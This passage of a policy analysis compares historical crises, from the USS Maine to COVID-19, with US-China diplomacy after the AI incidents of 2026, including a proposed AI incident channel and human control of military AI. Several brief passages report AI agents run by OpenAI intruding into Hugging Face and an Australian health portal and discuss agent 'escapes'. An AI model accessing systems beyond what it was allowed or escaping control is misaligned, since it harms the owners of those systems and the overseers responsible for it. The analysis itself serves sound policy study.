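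Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two sessions of nine days each. Smith thinks they could work quickly because the talks were practical and kept away from political attention. More than four years passed between the American proposal and the signing, so governments took far longer to start negotiating than to negotiate.

John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during a summit between the two countries' leaders. The State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972) records that it came into force the same day. The summit may have given the naval staffs a useful deadline, but they had finished the first round of talks months before.

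Ships on both sides already had to follow international rules for avoiding collisions. The agreement added rules for ships that deliberately operated close together. A ship shadowing another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at a passing ship of the other navy, or shine searchlights on its bridge.

According to FAS, each side would normally give three to five days' notice of planned actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through the naval attachés at their embassies. Officers therefore had a regular way to raise complaints without involving national leaders.

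The agreement also provided for an annual meeting to review how it was working. At the first, officers recognised that they needed rules for non-military vessels. So in May 1973, within a year of the agreement, the two countries signed a protocol promising not to simulate attacks on each other's non-military ships.

This was a confidence-building measure, so it did not limit the size or weapons of either navy. Neither side had to admit inspectors, because a captain could see whether another ship was coming too close or aiming its guns. The victim of an AI intrusion cannot directly see what the agent's operator did.

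The main evidence that the agreement worked is that both countries kept it through very different periods in their relations. American and Russian delegations celebrated its 40th anniversary together in 2012, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). Ten years later, war in Ukraine made another celebration unlikely. In January 1998, the United States signed an agreement with China to consult on military safety at sea, which suggests that American officials thought regular naval talks with another rival were worthwhile.

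But a long-lasting agreement may not have prevented many collisions. Even if incidents fell after 1972, the cause could have been better relations or fewer encounters between the ships. A fair test would compare the share of encounters that were dangerous before and after the agreement. The agreement also applied only on and over the high seas, so the two countries could still argue about what was allowed in waters that one of them claimed.

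Chernobyl shows how quickly states can respond to a disaster, but the naval case may be a better guide to the AI incidents of 2026. The naval incidents and the AI intrusions were both repeated events, most of them well short of catastrophe, in which a mistake could look like preparation for an attack. The comparison has limits, because ships fly flags and naval officers obey their governments, whereas private companies run many AI agents and the victim of an intrusion may not know which company to ask.

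### The financial crisis and WannaCry

In 2007–08, losses in the American mortgage market spread through banks that depended on one another for credit. All the major economies suffered bank failures and frozen credit at about the same time. Wilkinson and colleagues add that regulators understood how the trouble spread and shared a technical language for discussing it. In April 2009, the G20, a group of large economies, replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board. The Basel III rules on how much capital banks should hold followed in December 2010.

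Most major financial centres, including those of the United States and China, follow Basel III, although it is not a treaty and governments have to put its rules into their own laws. Regulators score the world's largest banks by their importance to the financial system. A bank that scores above certain thresholds automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, so regulators do not have to argue each time about whether to act. People still disagree about how well the response to the crisis worked, but it shows that rival countries can adopt the same technical standards without signing a treaty.

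The WannaCry attack of May 2017 produced much less international change. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment to release them. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost an estimated $8 billion worldwide. In Britain it affected over a third of National Health Service trusts and cost the service £92 million. WannaCry used a software flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. By the first evening, a security researcher had stopped its spread by buying an internet domain name. Investigators later attributed the attack to a group linked to North Korea.

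Britain responded by centralising its handling of major cyberattacks. Governments also made it clearer that hospitals should be off limits, building on norms that UN experts had begun to develop by 2015. But they created few new international institutions or procedures. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that this was because no existing institution had jurisdiction over the attack or procedures ready to use.

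There are other possible reasons. Organisations could protect themselves by installing the patch, without a foreign government's help. WannaCry was also a deliberate attack, and a government behind one would have no reason to report it. The Chernobyl conventions work only if a state is willing to admit that it has had an accident. After an AI accident, the company responsible might be willing to help, as OpenAI was after the Hugging Face intrusion. A notification agreement would then be more useful to governments than it would have been after WannaCry.

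## Past crises that deepened division, and what made the difference

Other crises made countries more hostile to each other, or left them arguing for years about what had happened. In 1898 the United States and Spain held separate inquiries into the explosion that sank an American battleship, reached opposite conclusions and were at war within ten weeks of the sinking. Governments withheld evidence or refused to talk after a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, and a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a dispute over where the virus came from divided governments that had good reason to cooperate. Two of these crises also led to useful international agreements.

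### The USS Maine, 1898

By 1898 Cubans had been fighting for independence from Spain for three years, and many Americans wanted their government to intervene. After riots in Havana in January, President William McKinley sent the battleship Maine there. On 15 February an explosion destroyed the ship and killed 266 of its crew. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Introductory Essay*, there was no immediate demand for war. The navy's leading explosives expert thought a coal fire had set off ammunition stored nearby, and the navy secretary, John D. Long, also believed it was an accident.

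Spain proposed a joint inquiry within three days. The American consul general in Havana passed on the request on 18 February, and Washington replied the next day that it would investigate alone but help the Spanish with their own inquiry. Rickover (1976), in *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*, recounts that Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant navy secretary, argued that the American public would not accept a joint inquiry. Rickover, an American admiral, thought Roosevelt was probably right. McKinley also had a legal reason to refuse. The Chronicle's *President Refuses Request to Allow Co-operation*, printed in Georgia that month, explained that the ship remained under American jurisdiction even in a Spanish harbour. The same edition quoted a senator as saying he would not sit at a table with a Spaniard without a stiletto in his pocket.

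Each inquiry lacked evidence that the other country held. The Spanish investigators needed to know how the Maine's crew ran the ship and what it carried, but they had to rely on people who had been in the harbour, whose testimony appears in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Extract from the Report of the Spanish Commission on the Maine Catastrophe*. Witnesses had heard a single explosion and seen no column of water, and nobody found dead fish, which usually floated up after underwater blasting. The investigators also found no cables for detonating a mine, and the harbour had been too calm for the ship to have drifted onto one, according to the Command's *Remember the Maine! To Hell with Spain!*. They concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship.

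The American court of inquiry had the crew's testimony and better access to the wreck. It ruled out an accident on board largely because the captain, Charles Sigsbee, and his officers testified that they had followed safety procedures, though they were not neutral, since an accident would have been their fault. Navy divers examined the wreck in filthy water where they could see very little, and a young officer trained in ship design tried to interpret their descriptions. Part of the keel had bent upwards into an inverted V, just forward of the magazines that had exploded. The court decided that only a mine could have done this, but did not name anyone responsible.

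The two governments also disagreed about whether they had cooperated. McKinley told Congress that Spain had been given "the fullest opportunity" to investigate at the same time as the United States. The Spanish investigators complained in their report of an "unfortunate refusal" to cooperate and said they could not examine the ship's interior. According to Rickover, Sigsbee gave the Spanish some plans of the ship and invited them to watch a few early dives. This helped somewhat, but a joint inquiry would have needed much more.

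After the court blamed a mine, demands for action became overwhelming. Spain offered in April to let experts chosen by the maritime powers determine the cause of the explosion, but Congress authorised force on 20 April and declared war five days later. That December, Spanish commissioners were still protesting that the United States had refused an international investigation, according to the Marlborough Express' *President M'Kinley's Message* (1898).

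Later investigators weakened the case for a mine. Army engineers built a dam around the wreck in 1910 so the navy could examine it properly. A second board again blamed an explosion outside the ship, but put it in a different place. Rickover's study, the navy's third investigation, concluded that the explosion had probably begun inside. The U.S. Navy now considers the evidence for an internal accident overwhelming, but History Matters notes that some recent authors blame rogue Spanish officers using primitive mines.

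A joint inquiry might not have found the truth in 1898, since its members would have depended on the same divers in the same muddy water. They could more plausibly have agreed that the cause was unknown. That agreement would have made it harder for newspapers to present the American court's finding as proof of Spanish treachery, though Americans who already hated Spain might have rejected the inquiry.

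### Korean Air Lines 007, 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed hundreds of kilometres off course between Anchorage and Seoul and crossed Soviet territory. Moscow first claimed that an unidentified aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September American diplomats played recordings of the Soviet pilot's radio messages at the UN Security Council. The same day Moscow admitted that its forces had stopped the flight, but said the airliner had been spying.

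President Ronald Reagan called the attack a "crime against humanity", and American officials presented it as the deliberate killing of civilians. The journalist Seymour Hersh later reported, in *The Target Is Destroyed* (1986), that American intelligence analysts had soon seen evidence of a mistake and thought Soviet commanders had taken the airliner for an American reconnaissance plane. The State Department also had to correct its transcript of the recordings, which had left out the pilot's report of firing cannon bursts. Both governments had claimed more than their evidence supported, although the Soviet account was much further from the truth.

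Soviet crews secretly recovered the airliner's flight recorders that autumn. In documents that the Russian government released in 1992, the defence minister and the head of the KGB advised keeping the recorders secret because the data might help the West's case. Russia gave the tapes to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, in January 1993. ICAO's investigators concluded that the airliner's crew had not noticed that the autopilot was not following the planned route. They also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was on a reconnaissance mission and had not done everything they could to identify it.

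For almost ten years, the Soviet and then the Russian government held the best evidence about why the plane had strayed. The evidence contradicted the claim that the plane was spying and did not excuse the attack. Soviet leaders chose to leave the dispute unresolved rather than reveal an embarrassing answer.

The attack worsened relations that were already bad. The United States closed the offices of the Soviet airline Aeroflot, and the Soviet foreign minister cancelled his trip to the UN after local American authorities refused to let his plane land at civilian airports. But Reagan kept arms-control talks going. Soviet negotiators did not leave the talks on medium-range missiles until November, when new American missiles began arriving in West Germany.

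Governments also made flying safer. In May 1984 ICAO's members agreed to amend the main treaty on civil aviation to explicitly bar states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The amendment took effect in 1998. In 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to set up direct communications between air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. Reagan also promised airlines free use of the Global Positioning System (GPS), the American satellite navigation system, once it was ready. Governments took these steps without settling why the airliner had strayed or whether Soviet commanders had known it was a civilian plane. After an AI incident, rivals might likewise agree to connect their technical emergency teams while still accusing each other of causing it.

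### The 2001 collision and the 2023 balloon

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, was killed, and the damaged American plane landed on Hainan without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried for hours to reach senior Chinese officials, who did not take his calls. China said the American plane had turned suddenly into the fighter, while the United States said the Chinese pilot had been flying dangerously close.

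China held the plane and its crew of 24, so it controlled much of the evidence. The two governments never held a joint inquiry. They ended the immediate crisis after 11 days with a letter in which the United States said it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for entering Chinese airspace without verbal clearance. The letter did not accept blame for the collision. Chinese media could call it an apology, while American officials could deny it was one. China released the crew but did not return the plane until July, after it had been taken apart.

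The two countries had agreed in 1998 to consult on military safety at sea, but Prueher's calls still went unanswered. They did not hold a special meeting under that agreement until September, after Washington had restricted military contacts for months. Relations then improved quickly because the attacks of 11 September gave both governments a shared concern about terrorism. In 2014, thirteen years after the collision, they agreed on rules of behaviour for encounters between their military ships and aircraft.

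The 2023 balloon did no comparable harm, but it disrupted higher-level diplomacy. It entered American airspace over Alaska in late January, crossed parts of Canada and then flew over the continental United States. China expressed regret and said it was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. The United States said it was a surveillance balloon. On 3 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, and the next day an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart soon afterwards.

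CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023) treated the balloon incident as a sign of fragile relations and the danger of miscalculation, and urged the two countries to develop confidence-building measures for military AI. The United States could learn more about the balloon without a Chinese admission because it had recovered the debris. In June the Pentagon said it had assessed that the balloon did not collect intelligence while over the United States. The Pentagon did not accept China's claim that the balloon was for weather research, but its conclusion was less alarming than much of what American politicians had said in February.

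Blinken made his visit that June, and the two presidents agreed to restore high-level military communication in November. The balloon therefore delayed talks without ending them. China had already suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, so the balloon alone does not explain the defence minister's silence.

### COVID-19

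COVID-19 did far more harm than these earlier incidents and gave every government a reason to share evidence. The first known cases appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. Governments and scientists have since argued about whether the virus passed naturally from animals to people or escaped from a laboratory. American and Chinese officials traded accusations over this scientific question. In March 2020, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump called it the "Chinese virus".

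Asking for an inquiry could cause a dispute. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent investigation into the pandemic's origins. China's ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian goods, and in May China imposed duties of about 80 per cent on Australian barley. China said it imposed the duties in response to unfair pricing, but many Australians saw them as punishment for the call. A middle power that proposed an inquiry into an AI incident involving a Chinese company could fear similar treatment.

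The World Health Organization (WHO) sent experts to Wuhan for a joint study with Chinese scientists in January and February 2021. International members said China gave them summaries of early cases but refused to share some of the raw data. The team's report, published in March, called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, immediately said that this possibility needed further investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. In July China rejected his plan for a second phase of the study, which included audits of laboratories in the area.

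WHO then appointed a scientific advisory group, which reported in June 2025. It found that the available evidence favoured a natural origin but could not exclude a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied information the group had requested. The US and Chinese governments still disagreed. That April, the White House had published a web page promoting the laboratory explanation, and a Chinese government paper had suggested that the virus might have appeared in the United States earlier than in China.

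The inquiry was called joint, but one side decided what evidence the other could see. A joint report may not bring rivals closer to agreement if some investigators had to rely on summaries of the evidence.

Scientists cooperated much better than their governments did. They shared genetic sequences as the virus changed and developed vaccines quickly, although rich countries then bought most of the early supply. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the global response as "disjointed" and treat it as a cautionary tale.

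Even so, the pandemic led to new international rules. In 2024, governments revised the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. They had also decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. In it, they promise to cooperate more closely on prevention and on access to vaccines and treatments, but WHO cannot enforce the agreement.

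The United States took no part in adopting the agreement. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump had ordered the country to leave WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. China supported the agreement, so only one of the two rivals is likely to join. Countries cannot begin signing until WHO's members adopt an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Members had planned to consider the annex in May 2026. Once it is adopted, 60 countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Governments wrote both Chernobyl conventions in less than a month, partly because they left out the most sensitive questions.

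### Five conditions compared

Comparing these cases with the crises that led to agreements suggests five conditions that may matter: a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, an existing body that both sides trust, a ready-to-use solution, and aligned political interests. The table applies them to eight cases. The entries are judgements, and a historian could reasonably disagree with several.

| Crisis | Clear cause? | Harm across borders? | Existing trusted body? | Ready solution? | Aligned interests? | Result |
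|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet naval incidents, to 1972 | Mostly | Yes, both navies | No | Partly | Yes | Agreement |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Origin yes, full explanation later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Two treaties |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | New board and banking rules |
| Maine, 1898 | No | Yes, mainly one side | No | No | No | War |
| Korean Air Lines 007, 1983 | Attacker yes, reasons no | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only on air safety | Hostility, then safety measures |
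| Collision, 2001 | No | Yes, mainly one side | Weak | Partly | Partly | Contacts cut, then restored |
| Balloon, 2023 | Purpose disputed | Slight | Weak | No | No | Visit postponed |
| COVID-19, 2020 onwards | No | Yes | Yes, but contested | Partly | No | Dispute, then treaty without the United States |

Cross-border harm does not explain why some of these crises led to cooperation and others to division. COVID-19 harmed almost everybody, yet it divided the United States and China. Having an international organisation already in place was not decisive either. The IAEA helped governments agree after Chernobyl, but WHO could not make China provide data or keep the United States as a member. The American and Soviet navies reached their agreement without any international organisation.

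States seem more likely to cooperate after a crisis when its cause is clear. After Chernobyl and the financial crisis, governments could tell what kind of rule was missing before they had a full explanation. In the other five cases, governments disagreed about what someone had intended or whether they had been careless, and each had a reason to favor the interpretation in which the other was at fault.

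But good relations between states may help investigators establish the cause of an incident. The reason flight 007 changed course stayed unclear because Soviet leaders hid the recorders, which they might have released if they had trusted Washington more. A state could likewise withhold complete logs from investigators of an AI incident. If good relations make states more willing to share evidence, clear evidence and cooperation would appear together even if the evidence didn't cause the cooperation.

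Aligned interests fit the results best, but this condition is also the easiest to judge with hindsight. Someone who knows that the navies reached an agreement will naturally conclude that their interests were aligned. A fairer test would be based on what each side wanted before the outcome was known. The ozone layer is a better example because interests changed before the agreement. After scientists warned about ozone-depleting gases in 1974, chemical companies resisted limits on them for a decade. By the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, the American company DuPont had profitable alternatives and supported regulation.

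Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. Even if every answer were a plain yes or no, five conditions could combine in 32 ways, so at least 24 combinations would have no example. The cases are also a poor sample because they are famous. Historians write much less about collisions that officials settled with a telephone call, and those quiet successes might have met few of the five conditions.

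### Whether incidents accelerate existing divisions

One explanation for these mixed results is that an incident speeds up whatever change was already under way in relations between two countries. If relations are getting worse, each side thinks the incident confirms its fears, and if they are improving, leaders use it as a reason to settle a problem.

The Maine fits this explanation well. Spain had promised Cuba limited autonomy in late 1897, but the American government mistrusted the offer and the revolutionaries wanted full independence, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battleship Maine*. McKinley's *Message to Congress Requesting a Declaration of War with Spain* gave four reasons for intervening, all concerning the war in Cuba: the suffering there, the safety of American citizens, damage to trade, and the danger and expense to the United States. He used the Maine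 to illustrate them, arguing that the explosion proved Spain could not keep an American ship safe in its own harbour, even if Spain had not laid the mine.

Gravlin, in *Maine, Sinking of the USS*, calls it simplistic to treat the sinking as the cause of the war, and points out that McKinley tried to avoid war for a month after the court blamed a mine. But many more Americans demanded action after that finding, so the explosion and the inquiry probably brought the war forward or made it harder to prevent.

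The American and Soviet record is a more useful test, because the same two rivals behaved differently at different times. They completed their naval agreement in 1972, when their leaders were trying to improve relations. The airliner attack came in 1983, during a bitter dispute over missiles in Europe, and made relations worse. In September 1986, after Chernobyl, both countries signed the notification treaty, ten months after Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, held their first summit. The incidents were very different, so the comparison is rough, but in all three cases the outcome matched the direction relations were already taking.

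The balloon incident is harder to fit to the theory because it changed the direction of relations for a few months. It interrupted an improvement that the American and Chinese presidents had begun at a meeting in November 2022 and that Blinken's visit was supposed to continue. The pandemic is also an awkward case, since the United States and China had signed a partial trade deal in January 2020, only weeks before they began blaming each other. A supporter of the theory could answer that the deeper rivalry was growing all along, but almost any outcome will fit if supporters can choose between the short-term and the long-term trend after seeing the result.

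An incident could widen a division even if both sides reason sensibly. Suppose that before any investigation, a trusting official puts the chance that an incident was an attack at 10 per cent and a suspicious official puts it at 60 per cent. Both then see a clue that is twice as likely after an attack as after an accident. By Bayes' rule, each official doubles the odds of an attack, so the trusting official's estimate rises to 18 per cent and the suspicious official's to 75 per cent. The gap between them grows from 50 percentage points to 57.

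Now suppose the clue is 100 times as likely after an accident as after an attack. If both officials accept it, the trusting official's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to about 0.1 per cent and the suspicious official's to about 1.5 per cent, so they almost agree. Conclusive evidence can therefore bring two people together if neither suspects forgery, even when an ambiguous photograph of a damaged keel would leave them further apart. Rivals may need much stronger evidence than allies to reach the same conclusion. They may also lose the chance to agree if governments announce an explanation while the evidence is still weak and later feel unable to retract it.

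### What systematic research suggests

Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl's *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (1995) found that large political shocks, such as world wars, civil wars and major changes of territory, preceded the beginning of nearly all the long rivalries it examined and the end of most of them. The same kind of event could thus create a rivalry or help to end one, though many shocks did neither. The study did not cover AI, and even a serious AI intrusion would be small compared with these shocks.

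Research on natural disasters gives more support to the idea that incidents accelerate existing trends. Ilan Kelman's *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012) examined cases in which hostile countries or groups suffered disasters and found that disasters sometimes sped up peacemaking that had already begun, but did not create lasting peace by themselves. Greece and Turkey, for instance, became friendlier after helping each other through earthquakes in 1999, but their foreign ministers had started talking before the first one. However, governments recovering from an earthquake do not have to decide whether a neighbour attacked them. An AI incident that both sides recognised as an accident would resemble these cases more closely than one whose cause they disputed.

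Studies of repeated confrontations are less encouraging. In *When Will They Ever Learn?* (1983), Russell Leng followed six pairs of evenly matched states through three successive disputes each, and found that they tended to bargain more coercively from one dispute to the next. Michael Colaresi and William Thompson's *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002) found that a crisis between rivals was more likely to escalate to war if they had already been through others. The earlier crises need not have caused the escalation, because rivals that keep having crises may have more serious quarrels to begin with. These confrontations were also deliberate, not accidental. If governments come to see repeated AI intrusions as deliberate confrontations, a small intrusion late in the series could cause more trouble than a larger one at the start.

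## What governments did after the incidents of 2026

The responses to the AI incidents of 2026 are the first direct evidence of how governments react when AI agents break into other people's systems. By the end of November, the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel, and their presidents had reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Over the same months, the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and China threatened to respond.

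This evidence is limited because the known incidents did little damage, and none seems to have caused a serious dispute between the two countries. In mid-November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche still described such a case as hypothetical in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### Before the September proposal

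In May, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had last held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, those talks did not continue after the change of American administration, mainly because of how they were staffed.

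The US and Chinese governments also gave more attention to AI security at home. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on the subject in June. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi urged countries to set up early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

Distrust was growing too. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, which the US government justified on cybersecurity grounds. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies. In China, a national database of software flaws had listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba had banned its staff from using the model. Xiao worried that such moves could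 undermine the new dialogue before it began.

Xiao saw the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason for the two countries to talk. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai had helped to contain the OpenAI agents, which Xiao took as a sign of how important international cooperation is in an emergency. But anyone can download an open-source model, so this help required no decision by the Chinese government. Xiao suggested that agencies in both countries designate emergency contact points for AI. The article appeared on 3 September, about three weeks before the governments agreed on something similar.

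### Bessent's proposal to He Lifeng

Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September, after talks in New York with China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Bessent described a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). He said it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move towards more transparency. Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

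The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that he expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI dangers and how to communicate during an incident. He wanted both sides to agree on the leading dangers, and gave uncontrollable agents and hackers outside government as examples.

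Bessent said in the same interview that the Hugging Face intrusion was the responsibility of OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", and that AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted. A foreign government might accept that OpenAI should pay for the damage and still wonder whether the company had been acting for Washington.

### The Washington summit

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports that Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and said this was China's position as well. Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump's description of the Chinese position is hard to reconcile with Xi's July speech, in which he called for new laws and monitoring of the technology.

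Each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one.

| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
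| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The two accounts differ only slightly. The American wording would allow the next exchange in October and presents the dialogue as already existing. The descriptions of the incident channel match almost word for word, apart from the name of the technology, which is useful evidence that both governments meant to agree to the channel.

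The two governments disagreed slightly over what to call the technology. According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying it "respects the US side's wording", which politely avoids adopting the term. A warning line can work with two names if both sides mean the same technology. But the White House had reported an agreement that Beijing did not confirm, which is a reason to be careful with later American accounts of what Xi accepted.

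According to the Chinese account, the two countries' armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum could matter after an AI incident too, because officers who found an intruder in a military network would probably call their own commanders before anyone at a civilian agency.

### What neither text defines

Each government devoted one sentence to the incident channel. Neither sentence requires companies to report incidents or specifies what should trigger an alert, what should happen afterwards or who will staff the line.

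Without a trigger, officials have to decide for themselves what counts as an incident. Bessent variously described them as incidents that could affect national security, "AI safety incidents" and, in November, "serious incidents". Specialists disagree as well. Paul Triolo thought the trigger would likely be unauthorised access by an AI agent, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent had broken into a Chinese health portal as OpenAI's did in Australia, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not, since the Australian agency rated the impact as low. In comments to the news agency AFP, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

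It is also unclear who will staff the channel. Bessent and He discussed it in New York but spent much of that meeting on tariffs. In 2024, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the AI talks, and a regional department of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. None of these offices is the obvious choice. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the technical knowledge but only governments can make decisions in a national crisis. Whoever answers the line will need to reach both technical experts and government decision-makers quickly. Melanie Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting the control of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two countries' leaders.

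Neither government announced that it would require companies to report incidents to it, although companies usually learn of them first. Bessent wants AI developers to be liable for what their agents do. Liability would give them a reason to prevent escapes but, without a duty to report, also a reason to keep quiet about any escape the victim had not noticed.

The accounts also don't cover what happens after an alert. As of September, a government that received one would not have to reply, and the sender would not have to answer questions or show any records. Neither side had promised to hold off retaliation while it checked the other's explanation. LaRoche called a hotline a step in the right direction, but he thought it unclear how Beijing or Washington could assure the other, after an intrusion into sensitive infrastructure, that no deliberate attack was under way.

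Summits often leave such details to officials, so a one-sentence agreement is not a sign of bad faith. The progress those officials made in the next two months is a better test.

### From October to Bessent's November speech

A week after the summit, the United States had not yet proposed a procedure. On 3 October, Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the United States was going to propose one. Bessent was assuming that China would agree, according to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*.

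To explain why China had become more interested, Bessent also said that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". This is an American official's interpretation, and Chinese officials have mentioned other worries. The head of China's Ministry of State Security, for example, had warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability. If Bessent is right, an incident channel would address only part of the problem, because a company can shut down an agent running on its own servers but cannot recall an open-source model that people around the world have already downloaded.

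On 10 November Bessent spoke to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, which he said would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He hoped the two sides would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before their release. This was somewhat more ambitious than the September accounts, which had not mentioned testing. He reported nothing new about the channel, only that the two sides had agreed to establish it. He also warned that Americans should have no illusions about their differences with China.

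### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the Chinese account reported in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they promised to cooperate more closely on AI and drug control and to develop an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

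Bessent reported the most specific result on 20 November, when he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The lack of a text matters because Bessent described the agreement in different ways. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first speaks of "any military decisions that SI makes" and then of "major military actions". A rule about any military decision would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down an incoming missile automatically, while a rule about major actions might allow it. The word "involved" is also vague, since it could mean that an officer approves every strike or only the operation as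 a whole.

In either form, the agreement would go further than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi's repeated calls for human control make it plausible that he accepted such an agreement, but the evidence so far is mainly one American official's summary. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that he supported clear limits because commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. He added that nobody had yet worked out concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. The agreement would not have applied to the intrusions of 2026, because a private company was running the agents.

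### Whether the November dialogue took place

Both governments had promised an exchange on AI by the end of November, but it is unclear whether they held one separately from the presidents' meeting. The reports from Shenzhen in The Straits Times, AsiaOne and VOA describe that meeting but do not mention a separate session. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met privately.

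Those reports also give no trigger, contact point or starting date for the incident channel. A channel could exist without an announcement, since two technical teams could exchange telephone numbers privately. Specialists had expected little. Sisson foresaw no breakthrough in November, and Sam Bresnick thought the most realistic aim was a conversation about how each country saw the risks. The presidents could have had that conversation in Shenzhen. In September, Bessent had also scheduled the harder work of agreeing on how to communicate in an incident for Shenzhen, but no result is known.

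Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they are likely to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce. The truce expires on 10 January, so trade could easily take up most of their time.

### Competition in the same months

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The restrictions extend to chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy under licence.

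China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the matter. China can retaliate strongly because it produces minerals that American manufacturers need. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to end later in November.

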